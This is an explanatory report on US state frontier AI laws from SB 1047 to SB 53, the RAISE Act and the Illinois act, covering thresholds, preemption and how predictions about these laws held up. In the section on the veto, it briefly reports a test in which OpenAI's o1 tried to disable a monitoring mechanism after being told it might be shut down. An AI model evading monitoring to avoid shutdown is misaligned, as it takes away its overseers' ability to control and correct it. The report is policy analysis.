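# What was predicted about US state frontier AI laws, from SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and what happened

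## State laws on frontier AI and how to check predictions about them

US state frontier AI laws regulate the companies that develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California enacted the first, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three enacted laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks (a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk) and incident reporting. Over the same years, members of Congress and the Trump administration tried several times to override state AI laws.

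Each of these measures drew predictions. Opponents warned that companies would leave California, or that they would face fifty conflicting sets of rules. Some critics expected the laws to have little effect. Others thought that Congress, the president or the courts would soon block them. By December 2026 enough had happened to check many of these claims, but checking them requires knowing whom the laws cover and how a state law can lose its legal force.

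### Frontier models and the thresholds

A frontier model is an AI model at the leading edge of capability. These laws define the term more exactly, mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of training an existing model further, count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

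The threshold is 10^26 operations, or a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips running continuously would take a little under four months. Only an organisation with a very large computing budget can reach it. Before the state laws, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure as a threshold for which developers had to report to the federal government. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, noted at the time that SB 1047 drew on concepts from that order.

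SB 53 counts computing operations even though the worry is about what a model can do. The criteria it gives California's Department of Technology for reviewing the definitions each year partly explain why. Under these criteria, developers should be able to tell whether the law will cover them, before training begins if possible. The test should also be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Counting operations gives developers advance notice because they plan and pay for computing before they have a model to examine. Outside verification is harder, since others can often only estimate how much computing a developer used.

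Legislators knew that compute is a stand-in for capability. An early version of SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in 2024, also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set a firmer test, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. In the findings of SB 53, the legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that further legislation might then be needed. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but it cannot change the threshold itself, which would take another law.

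SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. This threshold measures the size of a company, whereas SB 1047's dollar test measured the cost of a model. Anyone checking a prediction that SB 53 would crush start-ups has to begin with the fact that a young firm could spend heavily on a model above the compute line and still have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed the threshold.

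### Why the states acted first

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI when California took up the subject, and still had not by early December 2026. State legislatures acted instead. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025. Most such bills concern matters other than frontier AI, such as deepfakes, biased automated decisions and the use of AI in health care. Colorado's much-disputed AI law, for example, dealt with discrimination by algorithms. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

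California's choices matter more than those of most states because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, and few developers would give up its market. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the state the "test bed" for governing frontier models. Once a company has published a safety framework to satisfy California, people in other states and countries can read it too. Other states also copy California's laws. Dougherty describes the Illinois act as modelled on the Californian and New York legislation.

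SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where a company has its offices, so moving its headquarters to Texas would not by itself take a developer outside the law. This is relevant to the often repeated warning that companies would leave California.

### How a state law can lose its force

A state law stays in force unless the state repeals it, Congress passes a law that overrides it, or a court rules that it violates the federal Constitution.

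Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which requires state laws to give way to the Constitution and to valid federal statutes. Congress can preempt expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a given matter. Preemption can also be implied. Conflict preemption, the form that matters most here, applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists several kinds of obstruction that the Supreme Court has recognised, including interference with a uniform federal system and with a federal regulatory ceiling.

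A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from having stricter rules, or a floor, which sets a minimum that states may exceed. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may have stronger pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. A new federal AI law could therefore leave SB 53 in force or override it, depending on which it sets. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 came close to a pure ceiling. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

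The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have kept states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without putting any federal rules in their place. The House adopted it, but the Senate removed it after strong objections, including from states, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump attempts to preempt state AI regulation through executive order* (2025).

California's legislators planned for federal action in SB 53. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state's Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. The act also preempts city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later that regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

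An executive order is a president's instruction to federal officials and cannot by itself repeal or preempt a state law. President Trump signed one against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, and Bullock (2025) concluded in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that it "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". The order instead told officials to sue states, to look for grounds to withhold federal grants and to draft a bill for Congress. It did not create a new right to sue. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the Justice Department must base any lawsuit on a federal statute or the Constitution. Federal agencies can generally preempt state law only where Congress has given them the authority. Even so, a legislature afraid of losing grant money may drop a bill that no court would have struck down.

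Courts can strike down a state law even if Congress has not acted. Critics of state AI laws have relied heavily on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade between them. Jed Stiglitz, a Cornell law professor quoted in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025), said that, at its core, this argument requires a law designed to favour in-state companies over outsiders. The Supreme Court largely agreed in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). However, an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), allows a court to strike down an even-handed law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The law that failed this test in *Pike* would have required a grower to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona. SB 53 treats Californian developers no better than others, so a challenger would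 probably have to rely on *Pike*. Bullock thought a federal court was unlikely to substitute its own weighing of a safety law's costs and benefits for a legislature's.

Companies could also challenge these laws under the First Amendment, by arguing that a state compels speech when it orders a company to publish information. Courts have already heard speech claims against AI laws, but not every case has settled the speech question. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused on 4 September to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and did not discuss whether its free-speech claim was likely to succeed. The law stayed in force, and xAI appealed.

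### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California. |
| 29 August 2024 | The California legislature completes passage of SB 1047. |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047. |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53. |
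| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws. |
| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, with agreed changes to follow. |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect. |
| 4 June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan release their draft House bill. |
| 6 July 2026 | Pritzker signs the Illinois act. |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. |

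### Five verdicts

Five verdicts are enough to sort the predictions:

- Borne out: what the speaker forecast happened, and by the stated date if there was one.
- Partly borne out: some of it happened, or it happened later or in a much weaker form.
- Not borne out: the date passed without the event, or the opposite happened.
- Not yet tested: the date, or the event on which the forecast depends, still lies ahead.
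- Cannot be tested: the forecast depended on something that never happened, or is so vague that no record could contradict it.

Many of the "not yet tested" predictions depend on courts or elections. The Minnesota ruling left open whether the First Amendment protects xAI's tool, so a forecast on that point remains untested. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected state rules to keep differing after the midterm elections, though a federal standard might follow. Nobody can check that forecast until the new Congress has sat for some time.

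Predictions about what would happen if a bill became law need more care. Suppose someone said in August 2024 that AI companies would leave California if SB 1047 became law. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, chiefly over which models it covered, as the law firm Foley & Lardner reported. The prediction isn't wrong just because the companies stayed, since the bill never became law. It should be marked "cannot be tested" unless a similar law passes later. SB 53 also requires developers to publish safety documents and report incidents, so it provides an indirect test of warnings about those duties. It lacks SB 1047's yearly outside audit and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, so its first year cannot settle warnings about either. The Illinois act does require yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into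 law* (2026), so it may later provide a test of the warnings about audits.

Many of the people who made predictions were also advocates in the dispute. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns against preemption, said that Trump's order was "going to hit a brick wall in the courts", as Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges* (2025) reported. Carson gave no date and named no court or state law, and the statement served the group's campaign. Bullock, who also criticized the order, made a prediction that is much easier to check. Bullock noticed that the White House had cut a reference to SB 53 from the leaked draft, and judged that this lowered the chance of the administration targeting the law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". In an earlier commentary, *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on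 AI Preemption* (2025), Bullock admitted to not knowing whether the government could lawfully withhold broadband grants.

The federal government made the same kind of claim as Carson. The Justice Department memo that set up a task force against state AI laws in January 2026 repeated the order's line that state-by-state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". A statement that is true by definition predicts nothing, so this one can be checked only if it is restated in terms of how many states have passed laws on the same matter and how much those laws' requirements differ.

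A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to find out what they stood to gain, and to judge only the part of the claim that events could have contradicted. The claim may still be true, as lobbyists' claims sometimes are. Legislative records can help show what a speaker stood to gain. For instance, a California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among its opponents.

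## What SB 1047 required and what each side predicted

SB 1047 would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take safety measures before training and releasing them, and California's attorney general could have sued those that did not. Newsom vetoed the bill, but readers can still compare each prediction with the version of the text it was about. The version matters because Senator Wiener rewrote important parts of the bill in August 2024, after many of the best-known warnings had appeared.

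### The bill as passed

The bill defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, with computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud rates when training began. Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), could also create a covered model. Under the final text from the California Legislature, this happened only if the original was a covered model and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, with computing that cost more than $10 million. California's Government Operations Agency had to update the two operation thresholds by 2027 and every year after that. It could not change the dollar amounts, which would have changed only with inflation.

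The duties were meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Casualties or damage on that scale also counted if a model caused them while acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

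Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, similar to what later laws call a safety framework. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

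Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests. SB 1047 went beyond a transparency law by also prohibiting the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, even if the developer had published everything about it.

Other duties continued after release. From 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer also had to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Incidents were events that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and they included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a serious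 failure of its controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Operators of very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

Employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, and developers could not stop or punish them. This protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. It applied to warnings about models below the thresholds too, if an employee had reasonable cause to think the model posed an unreasonable risk.

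Only the attorney general could enforce the safety duties in court. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations it was 30 percent. For a model whose training computing cost $100 million, those fines would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

### What changed in August

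Wiener's amendments of 15 August addressed several of the critics' complaints. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsor organisations, listed the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table combines his list with the final text and the June draft that a California Assembly committee analysed.

| Subject | Before the August amendments | Bill as passed |
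|---|---|---|
| Compliance documents | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no new criminal liability |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Fines | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
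| Fine-tuning | Compute threshold only | Compute threshold and more than $10 million |
| Shutdown | Any covered model | Covered models that the developer controls |
| Safety protocols | Sent to the regulator | Published with redactions |

Some of these changes weakened the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) put most weight on the change to enforcement, which Anthropic had requested, and said it left the attorney general unable to sue until critical harm had happened or was imminent. In the final text, that condition applied to fines, but the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. However, Calvin points out that Californian courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

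The standard of care changed to "reasonable care," the ordinary test in negligence cases, which courts have applied for centuries. Brookings thought the switch probably made the bill less demanding but easier for companies to predict. One requirement became stricter over the summer. The June draft would have started outside audits in 2028, and the final bill moved the start to 2026.

### Could developers have gone to jail?

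Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, sent legislators an open letter in June 2024 warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". About 140 startups signed it, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024).

The claim came from a clause in the bill at that time, which required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, a crime. In a reply of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called the claim a scare tactic and wrote that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury". The legal text supports him on this point, because a person commits perjury in California only by willfully stating something that they know to be false. An engineer who tested a model honestly and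 missed a danger would not have committed it.

Other opponents described the clause more accurately. *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), warned that a developer could go to jail for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new regulator. The *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) from NVCA, the venture capital industry's association, used nearly the same words. Under the drafts they were criticizing, anyone who misrepresented a model on purpose could be jailed.

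The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, made a better argument in a letter of 2 August (a16z, 2024). He accepted that perjury requires willful conduct, but noted that executives would have to swear to estimates, such as the size of the harms a model "may reasonably cause". Nobody can make such estimates precisely, so an executive who left out an unlikely disaster might fear prosecution even after acting in good faith. Brookings reported a related worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause, but also noted that perjury charges are rare and convictions rarer.

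Two weeks later, Wiener removed the perjury clause, so anyone who repeated the jail claim after that was describing an old draft. Another a16z prediction was that lawyers would tell startups to list every conceivable risk, which would make the documents less informative. The final bill would still have given companies some reason to do this, because it required a signed annual assessment of possible harms, but the veto meant the prediction was never tested.

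### Would the bill have crushed startups?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked in June whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". He argued that startups depend on openly available models, and that if those disappeared, Meta would be fine but "AI start-ups will just die" (Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in a *Fortune* op-ed that the bill would hurt "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them "predict every possible use of their model".

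LeCun's forecast was about indirect effects, so the bill's text can't show whether he was right. Li's was about duties, and the bill imposed none on budding coders. Even companies above the thresholds did not have to foresee every use. Earlier drafts stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", and the final bill required reasonable care.

In its August letter, a16z argued that the thresholds would not protect startups for long. It wrote that early-stage AI companies "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, and that several companies it had funded had each raised more than that. But the bill measured spending on the computing for one model, not the money a company had raised. Still, a16z was right that the bill did not exempt startups. It had no revenue test like the one later written into SB 53, so a new company with rich investors would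 have had every duty as soon as it trained a large enough model. Wiener's assurance that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups" relied on a guess that only large labs could afford to train such models.

The firm also compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s, whose limits on "supercomputers" would catch today's smartphones. That is a good objection to a threshold based on computing alone, but SB 1047 also had a dollar test to prevent this problem. As chips improve, 10^26 operations get cheaper, and once they cost less than $100 million, the bill would no longer cover a model trained with that many.

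One of a16z's numbers came from misreading the bill's thresholds. The firm counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year. But 3 × 10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Those three models had used that much computing in their original training, for which the threshold was 10^26. Wiener had written a month earlier that no publicly released model had reached 10^26.

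The firm was right that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". On 2 August, the draft set a compute threshold for fine-tuning but no dollar threshold. Brookings listed the claim among the misrepresentations, but it published in September, when the bill did have a $10 million minimum. However, a16z overstated the bill's reach when it added that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties fell on "developers", and even in the June draft, fine-tuning made someone a developer only if they used enough computing.

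### A startup that spends $2 million

Would SB 1047 have covered a startup that downloaded an open model, one that anyone may copy and change, and spent $2 million on computing to fine-tune it for legal work?

A startup's duties under SB 1047 depended first on which model it downloaded. If the model's original training took 10^26 operations or fewer, or cost $100 million or less, it was not a covered model and the startup had no duties. No open model available in August 2024 was a covered model.

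If the downloaded model had been large enough to be covered, the startup's version would have become a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The fine-tuning cost $2 million, so the startup would not have been a developer under the bill. It would not have needed a safety protocol, an auditor or a way to shut the model down, and it would not have had to report incidents.

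A startup spending $2 million on fine-tuning would very probably have fallen below the threshold even before the August amendments, when only the amount of computing counted. The final bill's two fine-tuning figures imply that 3 × 10^25 operations cost $10 million. At that price, $2 million buys 6 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so computing would have had to become five times cheaper for the startup to reach it. Under the new $10 million minimum, cheaper computing could no longer bring the startup under the bill, and Calvin stressed that no agency could lower that minimum.

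The company that released the original model would have kept its own duties, and its testing procedure would have had to address the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning by strangers. But the bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the startup's $2 million version was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one, so a court might have had to decide how far the original company was responsible for it.

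A commentator in CalMatters (2024) wrote that most startups and researchers would "feel no impact from this bill". They would have had no duties under it, but the example shows how they could still have been affected. A startup that builds on another company's model can suffer if that company stops publishing its models or a court orders it to shut one down, as a16z pointed out.

### The "kill switch" and open models

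Many opponents thought the bill would end the release of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In an open letter, a16z warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI" (Fortune, 2024). Li predicted that the shutdown requirement, which critics called a kill switch, would "devastate the open-source community". Lovely noted that a16z had recently invested in Li's AI company, which the op-ed did not mention.

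Critics reasoned that a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers, so it could not lawfully publish a model's weights if the law required it to be able to do that. Wiener answered in July that the requirement had never been meant to cover such copies, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

The June draft was unclear about whether the shutdown requirement covered models outside the developer's control. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The phrase about control appeared only after the derivatives. Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, which supports Wiener's reading, but a16z could fairly reply that the definition still required the shutdown of any covered model, whoever controlled it. Brookings, which was otherwise hard on the opponents,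 called this case ambiguous. The final bill added wording that limited the requirement to models under the developer's control.

That settled the dispute about the kill switch, but open-weight developers still had reason to worry. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the safeguards on an open model are easy to remove. Brookings cited an estimate that a determined person could strip them from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model could help someone build a weapon once its safeguards were gone, its developer might have had trouble persuading a jury that publishing the weights was reasonable. Brookings added that ordinary negligence law might have led to the same result without SB 1047.

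The bill's text therefore gave no basis for predicting that open-weight releases would end, except for very large and dangerous models, where the outcome was uncertain. The August amendments also limited the original developer's responsibility when its model had not materially helped the wrongdoer. The developer would not have been liable if someone could have built the dangerous system just as easily from scratch.

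### Would companies and talent have left?

In its letter, Y Combinator predicted a "massive incentive to move this innovation out of California", because companies elsewhere would be free of the bill's burdens. Wiener called this false, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered.

The bill, however, defined a developer as a person who trains a covered model, and did not mention doing business in California. a16z's Ramaswamy noticed the omission and concluded, contrary to Wiener, that a developer could escape the bill by leaving the state, since courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders. That presumption would probably not have protected a company that offered its model to Californians, because the company would have been releasing the model in the state. Wiener's position therefore looks stronger for the duties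 tied to release. For the duties that applied before training, such as writing a protocol for a model under development in Texas, a court could have ruled either way.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, made a more careful prediction. In a letter to Wiener of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". Incorporating elsewhere would have achieved little, because the bill applied regardless of where a company was incorporated. Withholding models was more realistic. a16z noted that Apple and Meta had recently kept AI products out of the European Union because of its regulations. The comparison is limited, though, because California is a large market and home to most of these companies.

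OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August, after the amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are matters of national security and states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. OpenAI (2024) also predicted that the bill would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but did not explain which of the bill's duties would make engineers leave. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill". That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules on weapons risks. But that objection concerned who should regulate, and did not support the prediction about engineers.

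Both sides argued from California's history. Ramaswamy cited figures showing that San Francisco and San Jose had lost tech jobs between 2022 and 2023, and pointed to Tesla's move to Texas. Wiener recalled that people had made similar predictions about the state's privacy law, and that San Francisco "quickly came roaring back" after some declared its tech scene finished. These examples don't isolate the effect of a safety law on AI developers, because companies move for many reasons, including housing costs and taxes, and an AI boom could hide the harm done by a bad law.

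Other warnings named no specific event, so they could not have been tested even if the bill had passed. In letters to lawmakers quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Meta said that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google predicted "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Her opposition mattered politically because she was a senior Democrat from Wiener's own city. The AI researcher Andrew Ng objected that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone, and the venture capital association agreed. That is an argument about how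 to design a law, which later events could not prove right or wrong.

The venture capital firm a16z made a more concrete prediction. It argued that the bill violated the dormant commerce clause and that legal challenges would "mire it in litigation". Someone may well have sued, but the outcome would have depended on the *Pike* test, which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. The firm assumed the answer to the second part of that test when it claimed that the benefits to California were "essentially nil".

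### What supporters expected

Supporters mostly predicted that the harms opponents feared would not happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and whistleblower, told Lovely that "the stifling of AI progress that critics doomsay about will fail to materialize" if the bill passed. Wiener predicted that companies would stay. The main reason to believe them was that the largest developers had already voluntarily promised the White House that they would do much of the testing the bill required. The Assembly committee made the same point when it called the requirements "not onerous". But those promises had no outside auditor or fines, so the cost of keeping them is weak evidence of the cost of complying with a law.

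The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. They spent much of the summer correcting descriptions of the text. House Democrats, for example, had claimed that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. *Setting the Record Straight*, Encode Justice's reply, pointed out that the bill did not require this and that a federal agency had published guidance in July. The final text only required developers to "consider" such guidance, which confirms the first point.

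Wiener also made mistakes about the bill. In his July letter to Y Combinator and a16z, he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The draft at the time allowed fines without any harm, and Wiener was still reluctant to give up that power when Anthropic asked for the change. Even the final bill allowed fines for an imminent threat.

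On 7 August 2024, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, signed a letter supporting the bill with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They expected that severe risks from AI, such as helping people to attack infrastructure or develop weapons, "could emerge within years, rather than decades". Unlike most of the summer's predictions, this one did not depend on the bill becoming law. It is also hard to prove wrong quickly, because "could" allows for the risks never appearing.

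Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains large models, came out in favour in late August, calling it "a tough call", as KQED reported.

Anthropic changed its position over the summer. In its first letter, it did "not support SB 1047 in its current form" and asked for substantial changes, above all the removal of enforcement before any harm had occurred. On 21 August, the date of OpenAI's letter to Wiener, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this".

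## The veto of SB 1047 and what was expected to follow

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but he accepted much of the case for it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate and to the evidence behind the bill. Some of his reasons were predictions about where the danger from AI would come from, which readers can check against later events.

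The same day, Newsom asked three scholars to help the state develop an alternative (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had written against SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Their group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), contains evidence on most of Newsom's reasons for the veto.

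### Newsom's reasons

Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more dangerous.

Most of the warning signs that Bommasani and colleagues collected came from large general-purpose models, and the clearest ones in the nine months after the veto came from the companies that SB 1047 was aimed at. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. But Newsom had asked the group to study frontier models,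 so it was less likely to notice a dangerous small one. The group also cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that developers needed less and less computing for a given level of performance. Abilities that first appear in the largest models may therefore spread to models below a fixed threshold. Newsom wrote "may" and gave no date, so his prediction counts as not yet tested.

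The working group agreed with Newsom that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that training compute predicts risk badly because it ignores how developers distribute a model and how widely people use it. They advised against using compute alone but thought it could work as a first filter for developers who deserve closer attention. The tests they suggested for choosing a threshold closely resemble the criteria SB 53 later set for reviewing its definitions.

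Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk environment or handled sensitive data, but applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This misdescribes the bill, which regulated how developers trained and released models and set no standards for particular functions. His broader claim, that danger depends on the setting, fits some risks better than others. Bommasani and colleagues relied on an international scientific review that separated harms with established evidence, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, from risks with growing evidence, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The established harms depend heavily on how people use a system. The review tied the risks with growing evidence to rising capabilities, and those were the risks that SB 1047 addressed.

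Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill, explained in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* why rules on use would not stop such risks. People can quickly adapt a capable general model to almost any purpose, and a developer that has published the weights cannot control how they are used. Some risks might also arise before a model has any users. The working group cited a test in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism 5% of the time, after testers gave it information suggesting it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. The group did not think such results showed an immediate danger, but it concluded that oversight should cover what companies do internally as well as what they release.

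Newsom's last main argument was that rules should follow evidence. He wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of how their abilities were developing. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and complained that Newsom's office had not raised this criticism while there was time to amend the bill. The working group defined evidence broadly, to include simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons. It noted that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. On that definition, legislators can act on a well-supported forecast before anyone has been harmed.

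### Were these the real reasons?

Many supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom's explanation. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quoted, wrote that Newsom would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too. Mowshowitz noted that a few weeks earlier Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect", which is hard to reconcile with a complaint that it left out small models. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, was kinder in KQED's *California Blinks*. He said that few people in Sacramento could judge the bill's technical effects, and that with so many in the industry calling it dangerous, a veto may have seemed the safer choice.

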